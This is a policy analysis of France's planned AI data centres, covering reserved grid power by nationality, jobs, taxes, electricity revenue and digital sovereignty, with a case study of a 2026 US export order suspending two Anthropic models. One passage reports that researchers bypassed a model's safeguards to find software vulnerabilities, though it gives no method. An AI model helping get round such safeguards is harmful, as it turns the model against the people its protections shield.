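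Elsewhere the argument is more about electricity and water. On 3 December, the campaign group Data for Good published a map of European data centres, made with the journalists' collective Investigate Europe and the research firm Hubblo. The group estimates that a 400 MW site planned at Gauriaguet, north of Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*).

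The household figure seems to be based on the site running at full load all year, because 400 MW would then supply 730,000 homes with 4,800 kilowatt-hours each, roughly what a French home uses. At RTE's 20% load, the site would use as much electricity as about 146,000 homes. Campaigners have an interest in assuming a higher load than the government does. A developer could settle the question by publishing its expected load, and neighbours would probably be more receptive to the project if it did.

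SoftBank's sites should be easier to defend on land use than Fouju, since Bouchain is an old power-station site and Dunkirk is an industrial port. Bosquel, a village surrounded by fields, is more open to challenge. Even a failed legal challenge there could use up all the time between SoftBank's likely grid connection and its 2031 target if it kept lenders waiting for a year.

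## Who would own and use the capacity, and who would earn from it?

American companies will probably be the biggest users of the new capacity, although French companies have reserved more grid power for data centres than American ones. Developers from outside the EU hold only 53% of the reserved power, though critics often put the non-European share at over 90%. France would earn most from building the sites, making some of their equipment and selling them electricity. It would gain few permanent jobs, and most of the income from AI computing would go to the companies that rent the space.

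### Developer, operator and tenant

A French company operating under French law runs Digital Realty's four data centres in Marseille, but its American parent is based in Austin, Texas, and listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The inquiry by the Assemblée nationale reported that 60 to 70% of the customers in Marseille come from outside Europe.

Fabrice Coquio, who heads Digital Realty's French company, testified under oath that about half of the company's customers in France were non-European, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Fabrice Coquio* (2026). He said 60 to 70% of customers in Marseille were "foreign". He was answering a question about non-Europeans, so he probably meant non-European, though a few of these customers could be German or Italian.

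Marseille is also unusual because its cables connect Europe with Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and about a fifth of its traffic concerns India. The national figure is a better guide to what might happen at Dunkirk or Bosquel. The company told the inquiry in writing that 60% of its French revenue comes from non-Europeans, counting Bleu, a French cloud company that sells Microsoft's services, as European.

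Coquio also testified that Interxion, the European company that merged with Digital Realty in 2020, had served the same mix of customers when it was independent. He has an interest in saying so, but it makes sense, because a landlord of any nationality wants tenants who can pay. Interxion listed its shares in New York in 2011 because, he said, it could not raise enough money for such expensive buildings even in London.

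A French head office is also weak evidence of who owns or uses a company's data centres. Data4 has its head office in France, but the Canadian group Brookfield holds all its voting rights, according to *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations. Swen Capital Partners, a French investor in Data4's sites, says that long-term contracts with "tech giants" take up most of their capacity.

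Sometimes the tenant also owns the computers. At Eybens, near Grenoble, the developer DataOne puts up and maintains the building, arranges the power and controls who comes in. The customer, the Emirati company Core42, will install its own chips. DataOne told the inquiry that it could suggest European users to Core42, but that Core42 would choose.

The end users may be French even when every company supplying the AI is foreign. According to a government survey cited by the inquiry, 79% of French people who use AI use ChatGPT, and 14% use Mistral's Le Chat. If OpenAI rented space at Dunkirk, it could answer French users' questions from there and still collect their subscriptions in the United States.

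### What the 9% measures

The inquiry's best-known finding is that specialised French or European companies hold only 9% of the grid power reserved for new data centres. The figure comes from RTE's connection records, which the inquiry published only as totals by developers' business type and nationality.

| Type of developer (MW reserved) | France | Rest of EU | United States | Other non-EU | Total |
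|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre developers and operators | 1,259 | 125 | 1,340 | 1,144 | 3,868 |
| Hyperscalers | 0 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Energy companies | 1,899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,899 |
| Property and logistics companies | 3,300 | 310 | 880 | 1,930 | 6,420 |
| International investors | 125 | 50 | 0 | 580 | 755 |
| **Total** | **6,583** | **485** | **4,200** | **3,654** | **14,922** |
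| **Share** | 44.1% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.5% | 100% |

The 9% comes from the first row. French data-centre specialists have reserved 1,259 MW and those from other EU countries 125 MW, a total of 1,384 MW out of 14,922 MW. In August, Harrison Stetler described this 1.4 GW as the capacity of European origin, which leaves out another 5.7 GW that European energy companies, property developers and investors have reserved.

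The inquiry had good reason to look at the specialists separately. Energy companies and warehouse builders with land usually plan to sell or let it to someone else, so their nationality is a poor guide to who will run the computers. But the 9% figure compares European specialists with everybody, including the warehouse builders. Among specialists and hyperscalers alone, the European share is 24%, the American share 57% and other countries' share 20%. This is a fairer measure of how European companies are doing in the business, but 24% is still a poor result for a plan that Roland Lescure connected with digital sovereignty.

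The European share could be even lower. The inquiry did not explain how it classified companies such as Data4, which has a French head office and a Canadian owner. If it counted Data4 as French, some of the 1,259 MW should be counted as Canadian instead.

### Is over 90% in non-European hands?

By November, Kloetzli (2026) had written in *Data centers en France*, on the French environmental site Bon Pote, that non-European companies accounted for more than 90% of the power reserved for data centres, citing the inquiry. She apparently got this figure by subtracting the 9% from 100%, but the remainder includes EDF and French property companies as well as American hyperscalers.

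The table supports a figure of at most 53% for "non-European" companies. That is still slightly too high, because it counts all companies from outside the EU, including British ones. American companies alone hold 28%.

These data are from the spring, before SoftBank's announcement, and the reserved total has since risen to nearly 21 GW. Nobody has published a breakdown of the additional 6 GW. If developers from outside the EU had reserved all of it, their share of the total would now be about two-thirds.

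The figure of over 90% is roughly right, however, for the money pledged in February 2025 if it means money from outside the EU. The inquiry listed €94.7 billion of data-centre projects from the AI Action Summit. Apart from Brookfield's Data4, the investors from EU countries were Sweden's Evroc (€4 billion), Iliad (€2.5 billion) and Sesterce (€0.4 billion), which together made up 7% of the total. Leaving out the cancelled €10 billion project from Britain's Fluidstack raises the EU share only to 8%. The list assigns the whole €50 billion Emirati pledge to MGX, although Bpifrance is a partner. If Bpifrance paid €10 billion of that, the EU share of the remaining projects would be about 20%.

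French companies account for a much larger share of the reserved megawatts than of the pledged euros, probably because an energy company can reserve power for a site without announcing, or ever making, a multibillion-euro investment. Power reserved by a French company may also end up supplying a foreign company's data centre. Of EDF's old power-station sites, Montereau has gone to a subsidiary of France's Iliad, and Bouchain may go to Japan's SoftBank.

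The government's list of clients is about as mixed as the grid data. When the inquiry asked, the government's data-centre task force was helping 57 companies with land, permits and connections. Of these, 29 came from outside the EU, including 14 from the United States, and 21 were French. The inquiry criticised the government for not ranking projects by who would use them.

### Who is likely to rent the space?

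The inquiry expects hyperscalers to take most of the capacity, because owners will rent it to the highest bidder and hyperscalers can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros. Lenders also prefer hyperscalers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, notes that data-centre companies often lease to hyperscalers to get their money back faster.

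European cloud companies are much smaller. OVHcloud, the largest French one, invested €361 million in all of its 2025 financial year, according to the European Commission, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in a single quarter. Coquio puts the price of a data centre without its computers at €10 million per megawatt. At that price, OVHcloud could build about 36 MW with its entire investment budget. It could rent much more than that, but probably not several gigawatts.

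Even European companies with big plans may be building for American customers. Nebius, the Dutch company at Béthune, agreed in March to supply Meta with $27 billion of computing capacity from several sites. The inquiry did not establish whether Béthune was one of them.

Fouju is the best test of whether the state can secure capacity for European companies, because Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is a shareholder. Mistral has agreed to take up to 200 MW, and the project has a partnership with the École polytechnique, an engineering school. Beyond that, the Assemblée nationale inquiry found nothing binding that would reserve capacity for European companies. Mistral's 200 MW would be 14% of the 1.4 GW planned for the site, or 7% of the 3 GW the partners said in June they would expand it to.

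Bpifrance told the inquiry that it had partnered with MGX partly because of MGX's "excellent access" to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This made Cyrielle Chatelain seriously doubt that the campus would strengthen French sovereignty. She may be right, but Bpifrance could reply, perhaps also correctly, that without large tenants the campus would not get built and Mistral would not get its 200 MW either.

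Kloetzli's article also says the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. The Commission wrote that the three were expected to "drive 65% of the demand", which is different from running the data centres. Its source was McKinsey's article *The role of power in unlocking the European AI revolution*, which forecasts that hyperscalers will drive 65 to 70% of demand by then. The Commission took the lower end of that range and applied it to the three named companies.

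The difference matters for ownership. SOMO found from a contractor's disclosure that Amazon rents the first phase of a data centre near Paris from CyrusOne, another American company, so Amazon's demand fills a building that CyrusOne runs. But demand is the better measure of who gets to use the capacity, so the correct version of the forecast is hardly more reassuring than the wrong one. The forecast also covers Europe as a whole rather than France specifically, and McKinsey made it from a starting point in 2023, when far fewer companies were renting AI computing.

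A rough estimate for France is similar. It assumes that hyperscalers use all of the 2 GW they have reserved and that non-Europeans rent 60% of the rest, which is their share of revenue at Digital Realty. Non-Europeans, including the hyperscalers, would then use about 65% of the reserved capacity. For that share to exceed 90%, they would have to rent 88% of the capacity that hyperscalers had not reserved.

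Coquio told the inquiry that many of the projects announced at Choose France are buildings for one or two customers, while Digital Realty lets space to companies ranging from start-ups to technology giants. Masayoshi Son has said that SoftBank's customers are hyperscalers. If SoftBank, MGX and Brookfield all fill their campuses with hyperscalers, non-European companies could end up using nearly all of the new capacity. The tenants of most sites are still unknown, so any precise breakdown by nationality would be a guess.

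### How many jobs?

The government claims 15,600 jobs for all 71 projects announced at Choose France in 2026, or about €6 million of investment per job, but data centres create far fewer jobs per euro than the other projects. Trendeo, a French firm that tracks investment announcements, counted only 2,800 jobs for €67 billion of data-centre investment in 2025, or €24 million per job, according to *Data centers* (Montor, 2026). Most of the €67 billion must consist of promises, as developers had hardly started on the big campuses.

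Yoann Ferron, a recruiter at the employment agency Randstad, estimates that a 100 MW data centre needs about 30 people to operate it. The Assemblée nationale inquiry cited this estimate and concluded that developers were probably promising far too many jobs. At that rate, the first phase of SoftBank's plan would employ about 930 people. The roughly 10 GW pledged at the 2026 summit would employ about 3,000, or a fifth of the 15,600 jobs announced there, although it accounts for more than four-fifths of the money.

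Digital Realty's own numbers give about 15 times as many jobs per megawatt as Ferron's estimate. The company has 400 employees in France, and its subcontractors assign more than 1,500 people to keep its 17 data centres running. The buildings have grid connections for 400 to 450 MW, which works out to between 420 and 475 jobs per 100 MW.

Part of the gap comes from which workers are counted. Digital Realty's count includes guards, cleaners or electricians who work for other firms, and its own staff presumably include salespeople and managers. The buildings also differ. Digital Realty's sites are fairly small and serve many customers, who come to look after their own machines, and between 120 and 170 people pass through each Marseille centre a day. An AI campus packs more power into each hall and may have only one tenant. Amazon, which estimates jobs by floor area, expects 2.5 employees and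 4.8 outside workers per 1,000 square metres. If staffing depends on floor area, denser halls mean fewer jobs per megawatt. Staffing at SoftBank's sites will probably be closer to Ferron's figure than to Digital Realty's, though perhaps not as low as his.

The sociologist Loup Cellard accuses operators of exaggerating local employment by counting contractors and construction workers along with their own staff. His example is Data4's campus at Marcoussis, south of Paris, where the company reports that 1,100 people work. Only 15% of them work for Data4. Montor puts that at 165 jobs, or about eight for each of 20 buildings. Cellard says a logistics company would employ 300 to 400 people on a comparable area.

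His criticism of mixing the categories is fair, but leaving out the contractors undercounts the jobs. An electrician who works at Marcoussis every day has a job there, whoever pays the wages. The comparison with logistics is also disputable, because Ferron thinks data centres and warehouses employ about the same number of people for their size.

Building a data centre takes many more people than running it. Digital Realty's €300 million site in Marseille will employ 400 to 450 construction workers for two years. At €10 million per megawatt, the site would have a capacity of about 30 MW, for which Ferron's ratio gives nine permanent jobs. Those nine people would take roughly 90 to 100 years to do as much work as the construction crew. SoftBank's sites would also need many builders, although prefabricated modules should reduce the number. The construction jobs will end when the sites are finished,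 and further work will depend on new projects.

### The industry's 50,000

The industry is far more optimistic. France Datacenter, its trade association, and the consultancy EY forecast 50,000 direct jobs by 2030, more than 90% of them permanent. They argue the jobs are also unusually productive, each adding as much as €121,000 a year to the economy, against €89,000 in the car industry and €70,000 in food manufacturing. They also say each direct job supports another 1.5 elsewhere.

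EY's own survey undercuts the industry's claim that each direct job supports 1.5 others. Using figures from Insee, the national statistics office, it found 30,000 direct jobs in 2024 and 18,400 that were indirect or depended on workers' spending, which is 0.61 for each direct job. At that rate, 50,000 direct jobs would support about 30,000 others instead of 75,000.

The forecast of 50,000 depends on what counts as a data-centre job. Montor reports that other industry sources put the existing number at only about 11,300, little more than a third of EY's 30,000. Starting from EY's number, the industry would have to add 20,000 jobs by 2030 to reach the forecast. At Ferron's 30 people per 100 MW, that would take 67 GW of new data centres, more than the capacity of all of France's nuclear reactors. So the forecast can't cover operating staff alone, and presumably includes many people who design,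 build, equip and maintain the sites.

At Digital Realty's ratio of jobs per megawatt, which includes subcontractors, 20,000 jobs would require about 4.5 GW. In RTE's faster scenario, developers complete 4.3 GW of large projects by 2030. The industry's number is therefore conceivable, but only if AI campuses employ as many people per megawatt as Digital Realty's shared buildings and developers build much faster than they have so far. A total of 50,000 is more believable as a count of everyone whose income depends on a construction boom than as a permanent workforce.

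Most of the industry's recruitment is also in the wrong place for Macron's plan. It mainly needs workers in the Paris region and around Aix and Marseille, while SoftBank's named sites are all in the north.

### Taxes and electricity

Digital Realty expects revenue of about €500 million in France in 2026. It pays nearly €4 million a year in corporation tax and will pay €9 million in local taxes in 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale hearing. Together, these taxes equal 2.6% of its expected revenue. At the French rate of 25%, its corporation tax implies a taxable profit of only about €16 million. Depreciation probably explains part of this low figure, because the company has spent €2.5 billion on its French sites and deducts that cost over many years.

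If SoftBank's first phase paid as much tax per megawatt as Digital Realty does, the state and local councils would receive between €95 million and €160 million a year. The lower figure is based on tax per megawatt of grid connection, and the higher one on tax per megawatt that Digital Realty's customers have under contract. The estimate is crude because local taxes vary between towns, and it excludes income tax and social contributions on wages. The local share would be significant for a village like Bosquel, but the state's share would be negligible in the national budget. The corporation tax a foreign tenant pays in France depends largely on where its group books the profits.

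Electricity sales would bring in more. At a load of 60%, SoftBank's first phase would use about 16 terawatt-hours a year. If it paid €60 per megawatt-hour, an assumption rather than a published contract price, French generators would receive nearly €1 billion a year. Almost all of that would stay in France, much of it with state-owned EDF.

France would gain less than the amount of SoftBank's electricity bill, because it already exports its surplus electricity. A megawatt-hour that EDF sells at Dunkirk is one that it cannot sell to Germany, so EDF gains only if SoftBank pays more than foreign buyers would, or if they wouldn't have taken the power. A customer with steady demand may well be worth something extra to EDF because it owns nuclear reactors.

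Selling more electricity would also spread the grid's fixed costs over more units, which could benefit other customers. The Assemblée nationale inquiry said this depends on data centres paying the full network charges and not requiring new lines that cost more than those charges bring in.

### Equipment and the Dunkirk factory

French manufacturers have a better chance of profiting than French job seekers. Coquio says the structure and fittings of a building account for less than 20% of what Digital Realty invests. The rest goes on equipment such as electrical machinery, cooling and monitoring systems, some of which the company may buy from French or European suppliers. If SoftBank divides its money the same way, its €45 billion first phase includes more than €36 billion for such equipment.

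Schneider Electric is well placed to supply some of it. Its Dunkirk factory would employ 350 people, more than a third of the number needed to operate all three of SoftBank's named sites by Ferron's ratio. The factory could also export its modules, so it need not depend entirely on French data centres. This is probably the strongest part of Macron's economic case, but the factory is still only a plan, and its first orders will presumably depend on SoftBank getting permits and tenants.

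France will get almost nothing from the most expensive equipment. The inquiry found that data centres in France buy all their AI chips from Nvidia, so French companies add practically no value there. By Jensen Huang's figures, Nvidia's equipment would cost about twice as much as everything SoftBank has promised to build.

### Who would earn the most?

The largest source of income comes from selling computing, which turns electricity into answers that customers pay for. Arthur Mensch told the inquiry that electricity accounts for only about 10% of the total cost of doing this. France's great advantage, cheap low-carbon power, therefore applies to a small part of an AI company's costs.

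How much of the rest stays in Europe depends on who sells the service. The Assemblée nationale inquiry worked through three cases:

- If a hyperscaler serves French customers from a data centre abroad, none of the value stays in France.
- If the hyperscaler moves the work to a data centre in France, the country gains the construction, the operating jobs and the electricity sales, but most of the value still leaves the EU.
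- If a European company sells the service, uses its own models or open ones, and gets at least part of its money from European investors, most of the value stays in the EU.

Most of the planned campuses seem likely to fall into the second case. That is better for France than the first, which French users of American AI often have now. Opponents sometimes compare a foreign-owned data centre at Dunkirk with a French-owned one, but the likely alternative is a foreign-owned one in another country. The government tends to describe the second case as if it were the third.

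Investors also take a share of the earnings. Funds that own data centres typically pay their managers 2% of the invested money each year and 20% of the profits. The inquiry found that most of the capital comes from outside Europe. French savers can still benefit a little, because French firms such as Swen invest in some of these projects.

The inquiry also cited a theoretical paper from November 2025 by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton on countries that import AI. In their model, a foreign supplier with enough market power can keep the savings that AI makes possible. Prices in the importing country then don't fall, and workers whom AI has replaced may struggle to find other jobs. Athey and Scott Morton did not estimate the size of these effects, and they assumed that AI replaces workers. If they are right, France needs competition among AI suppliers more than it needs their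 data centres. The 200 MW for Mistral at Fouju might increase competition considerably, but a campus let entirely to one hyperscaler would not increase it at all.

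## Does foreign ownership defeat the aim of digital sovereignty?

Foreign ownership of the buildings harms French sovereignty less than many critics suggest, because a landlord usually can't read its tenants' data or switch off their AI models. But the buildings also add less to sovereignty than the government claims. The companies that supply the chips, cloud software and models have most of the power to inspect data or cut off a service. Most of them are American, and they would keep that power even if French firms owned every data centre in France.

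### Four meanings of digital sovereignty

French politicians from the far left to the far right say they want digital sovereignty, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Kloetzli cites a 2024 academic article by Adler-Nissen and colleagues, who found no single conception of it in the EU and called the notion "ambiguous". At least four meanings are common, and SoftBank's sites would fare differently under each:

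- France is sovereign if its data stays on French soil. Every data centre in France passes this test, whoever owns it.
- France is sovereign if French or other European companies own the infrastructure. SoftBank's sites fail, apart from Sesterce's minority share at Bosquel.
- France is sovereign if no foreign government can use its own laws to obtain the data or stop the service. The answer depends mainly on who runs the computers, and SoftBank hasn't named its tenants.
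- France is sovereign if it has command of the dependencies that matter most. This is the view of Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French think tank Ifri, who told Kloetzli that sovereignty does not mean living in autarky.

Nocetti's definition is the most useful of the four because it focuses on what would happen if a particular supplier stopped cooperating. It also doesn't require nationalising all the infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which dependencies are critical.

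David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, came close to this view when he testified to the National Assembly inquiry on 20 May 2026. He defined sovereignty as the capacity to make one's own law (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). He named three dangers: extraterritorial laws, a "kill switch" that abruptly ends a service, and a steep price rise for a technology France can't do without. He added that a supplier might be reassuring on one of these and worrying on another.

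European ownership is hard to define. Le Hénanff, the AI minister, told the same hearing that France and Germany were trying to define a "European digital service". France had proposed criteria such as the location of the company's head office, its staff in Europe and the European share of the value added. Chatelain, who wrote the inquiry's report, objected that she had heard nothing about who owned the capital.

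Amiel said that French or European publishers received 54% of the software orders that public bodies placed through the state's central purchasing agency. Chatelain replied that the figure included VMware, an American software company, because it had a head office in Ireland. SoftBank could meet much of the French definition in the same way, by setting up a company in Lille and hiring local engineers.

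### Who controls each layer of a data centre?

France has the most control over land and electricity. EDF would still own the ground at Bouchain, RTE would run the power line, and French authorities would issue the permits. A foreign investor could not withhold any of these. In an extreme case, the state could cut the power, though doing so would also cut off any French users.

A foreign owner of a data centre can raise the rent, refuse to renew a lease or neglect the cooling. Reading the data would be much harder, because tenants normally lock up their machines and encrypt what is on them. Having the building in France still has some value, because French courts can enforce the lease and the state can requisition property in a serious emergency. French courts can't directly enforce their orders at a data centre in the United States.

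Chips are different because French law can't make an American company deliver them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited purchases of advanced AI chips by most EU countries, though not France. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. Under a future embargo, chips already in France would keep working (Nvidia says it builds no kill switch into them), but operators could not replace or add to them. SoftBank's first phase would be especially vulnerable because tenants would still be filling it in 2031. A French-owned campus would have the same problem, since it would buy the same chips. Le Hénanff acknowledged that France would need a very long and expensive effort to become sovereign in microprocessors and software, if it ever did.

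The company that runs the cloud software has much more power over its customers than the owner of the data-centre building does. Its administrators can often see what customers store unless the customers hold their own encryption keys. Even then, computers normally have to decrypt data to process it, which can expose it. The company can also close a customer's account. French and European regulators can fine a company for doing either unlawfully, but only after the damage is done.

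The developer of an AI model can withdraw it from anyone who uses it over the internet, and may keep a record of what they type. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use in June 2026, so that it can detect attacks. Open models are safer in this respect because a company can download one and run it on computers in France, and the developer then has no practical way to withdraw it.

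### How American law reaches data in France

An extraterritorial law is one that binds a country's companies abroad. The best-known example in this debate is the US CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. With a warrant or similar legal order, US authorities can demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. They need grounds in a particular case, so they cannot search French companies' files at will. But moving those files from a data centre in Virginia to one in Dunkirk does not protect them from such an order if Microsoft still controls them.

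Under the General Data Protection Regulation, however, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, so an American cloud company that receives a US order for such data may have to break either US or EU law. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French public data to US authorities without French consent. He said it had never done so.

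France's main defence is SecNumCloud, a certificate that the national cybersecurity agency, Anssi, awards to cloud services. Besides technical security, the 2022 version requires the provider to have its head office in the EU and keep its customers' data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. These limits make it harder for a foreign court to obtain the data by giving orders to a parent company.

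The certificate gives weaker protection against a cut-off in supply. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, obtained it in December 2025 for a cloud service that uses Google's software. An American court would struggle to obtain S3NS's data through Google. But if Google had to stop supplying updates, S3NS's service would become less secure over time, and Thales would need to find a replacement.

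The government relies on this kind of protection for its own data. Amiel said that the national health-data platform had chosen Scaleway, a French cloud company, to replace Microsoft. The state's AI assistant, which 10,000 officials were testing in May, uses Mistral's models on a SecNumCloud-certified service run by the French company Outscale. Microsoft already has data centres in France, so when its own sensitive data is at stake, the government evidently cares more about who runs the cloud than about where the servers are.

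### Is SoftBank within reach of American law?

SoftBank's French sites could be subject to American law even though the company is Japanese. The CLOUD Act can apply to any provider over which US courts have jurisdiction, including a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, but it covers only data that the provider controls. SoftBank will have very little customer data to hand over if it only rents out halls with power and cooling, but it could have a great deal if it also runs the computers. In its release, SoftBank promised to "develop and operate" the capacity, which could mean either.

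SoftBank Group's stronger American connection is through its partners. It plans to work with SB Energy, its American developer of power plants and data centres, and it also owns the American firm DigitalBridge. If either company handled security at Dunkirk, a US court might be able to demand visitor logs or camera footage. That could matter to a defence contractor, but it would be much less serious than access to a tenant's files.

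The effect on digital sovereignty will depend most on who the tenants are. If SoftBank leased the Dunkirk site to Microsoft, the data there would be as exposed to orders from US authorities as it is in Microsoft's other data centres. If it leased a hall to Mistral, Mistral would control the data, while SoftBank would control physical access and cooling. A French cloud company could presumably rent space from SoftBank and still qualify for SecNumCloud, because the limits on foreign shareholders apply to the company that provides the cloud service. SoftBank expects to serve almost every kind of customer, including AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and research organisations.

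Washington could also put pressure on SoftBank without a court order. If the US government asked it to favour an American tenant in France, SoftBank would have a lot to lose by refusing, given its stake in OpenAI and its plans in Ohio. The Emirati partners at Fouju would also have reason to comply, since the United Arab Emirates needs American licences to import advanced chips for data centres at home. There is no public evidence that Washington has tried this with any of the French projects.

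### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of American AI. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the company received an export-control order covering both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

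Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that it had trained a new filter to block the technique in more than 99% of cases.

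The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first for a set of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, while foreign partners waited. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

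More data centres in France would not have kept the models available. The order depended on the user's nationality, so it covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Lille. Anthropic would have had to block both even if the model had been running in an EDF-owned building in Dunkirk. The French state could have seized the computers, but it would still have needed Anthropic's cooperation to run the model properly.

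French capacity would have been useful only to people who had another model to run on it. Mistral's customers and companies that had downloaded an open model didn't need Washington's permission. But if thousands of businesses had switched to Mistral that weekend, Mistral would have needed many more computers at once, and a campus that SoftBank had already leased to a hyperscaler for 15 years would not have provided them. If the government wants data centres as insurance against another cut-off, it needs some capacity to be left unreserved, or contracts that let European companies use the data centres in an emergency.

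The suspension affected two models for less than three weeks, which does not show that the United States is likely to shut down Europe's cloud services. A general shutdown would cost American companies a large part of their foreign business. But the suspension order took effect immediately, leaving customers no time to prepare, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as an escalation in Washington's use of export controls on AI. American companies also closed the accounts of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after the United States sanctioned him in August 2025.

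### Does it help to have the computers in France?

The government argues that France needs more computing power and is better off having it at home. Ten days before Lescure linked SoftBank's plan to digital sovereignty, Le Hénanff told the inquiry that France wanted data centres to meet its growing needs and to keep its data on its own soil, and "therefore be sovereign". She answered the objection that foreigners were paying by saying that investing in a data centre doesn't give a company access to the data, so people should distinguish the investor from the operator.

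She was right about that, since a Canadian pension fund with money in Data4 can't read a French hospital's records. But her distinction undermines her argument, because if owning the building gives a foreign investor little control over the computing, having it in France doesn't give the French state much control either.

Chatelain replied that a foreign company that operates a data centre in France gets the computing power, as Amazon does from its French sites. She asked how the government would ensure that European companies got access to the new capacity. Le Hénanff said she hoped the data centres would bring more autonomy, but cited no rule or contract that would guarantee it.

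Chatelain's more original worry was that foreign companies could lock up the capacity. Sites with a strong grid connection are scarce, and European data-centre specialists hold only 9% of the reserved power. If American tenants fill the best sites under long leases, a French cloud company that becomes successful in 2032 may have nowhere to expand. This is a better reason to worry about foreign developers than spying, because it could happen without anyone breaking a contract or abusing a law. The argument is less convincing if most of the reserved projects fail and RTE gives their power to other companies.

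The government's argument is stronger when it compares these projects with more foreign computing abroad. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, starts from the premise that Europe's shortage of data centres forces its companies to send critical work through foreign hyperscalers. New buildings could ease that shortage. They also give France some bargaining power, because SoftBank couldn't move €45 billion worth of buildings out of the country after a dispute. The economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way an investor's strong position weakens once it has built. Tenants would be in a better position than SoftBank because they could remove their chips, which cost far more than the buildings.

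Under France's screening of foreign investments, the Treasury can approve an investment, refuse it or attach conditions, in theory before construction starts. Le Hénanff praised this procedure, but it mainly covers takeovers of existing French businesses, so it would not generally apply to a new data centre on an empty site.

Some opponents go further and say that France is becoming a digital colony. Kloetzli reports that Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of the radical left, has called for France's "digital decolonisation" from the United States. The comparison makes some economic sense, because France would supply land and electricity, American companies would use them to produce a valuable service, and French customers would buy it. It works less well politically, because France, unlike a colony, can refuse a building permit, tax the owner or ban a supplier from government contracts. If France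 ends up with foreign campuses that serve mainly foreign companies, that will be largely because its government invited them without asking for much in return.

### What would the EU require?

The EU does not plan to require European ownership of data centres. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, would apply an ownership test only to some of the cloud services that public bodies buy. It would create four levels of assurance. The summary below follows Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

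| Level | Can a company from outside the EU control the provider? | Some of the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | Staff and infrastructure in the EU; measures against foreign access to data, interruption, sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | No, unless the Commission recognises its home country | The country must have adequate data protection, an open cloud market and no power to make providers disrupt their services |
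| 4 | No | The provider must control all the software, and no foreign company may control its development |

Nearly every cloud provider that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1. Governments would assess the risks and decide which sensitive services, such as healthcare or defence, needed a higher level. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees the proposal as an attempt to extend ideas that countries have already tried, notably in SecNumCloud.

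Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) went too far in claiming that no American provider could legally meet the standards. Level 1 is clearly open to American companies, and level 2 is formally open to them. But level 2 seems to require providers to fully protect their European customers from US trade controls, and it's hard to see how an American company could do that. Whether any can qualify will depend largely on what regulators accept as an adequate safeguard. The Commission had anticipated the problem, as it made its proposal nine days before the order to Anthropic.

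If SoftBank ever sold cloud services itself, it might find it easier than the hyperscalers to qualify for an exception at level 3. One condition is an EU decision recognising the country's data protection as adequate, which Japan has and the United Arab Emirates does not. The United States has one for companies that join a transatlantic data scheme, but after June it would struggle to show that it can't make American companies cut off foreign customers. As a landlord, SoftBank would probably not need to qualify at all, because the levels apply to cloud services.

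The Commission also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Every member state would have to create at least one zone where developers could get permits within 12 months, and some "strategic projects" could receive public support. Covington mentions conditions on sustainability and grid connections for these projects, and a preference for previously developed land, but no ownership test. SoftBank's plan for the old power station at Bouchain would fit this policy quite well. France's decision to open its fast procedures to foreign developers is therefore in line with the Commission's proposal, though neither does much for European ownership.

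The purchasing rules might not change much either. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo. One of their objections is that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk, so a public body could decide that a well-protected American service was safe enough, and Europe would remain just as dependent on it. Public bodies would also have to consider a bidder's contribution to European technology, but Covington notes that the Commission suggests giving this at most 15 of 120 points.

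Most customers are private companies and would not have to follow the rules. Le Hénanff put French public spending on digital products at about €4.3 billion a year, compared with about €47 billion for the large companies in the CAC 40 stock index. Private buyers might adopt the EU's levels voluntarily, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), another law-firm publication, predicts that the Act will become a wider reference point. But a company that is happy with Microsoft would have little reason to pay for a move.

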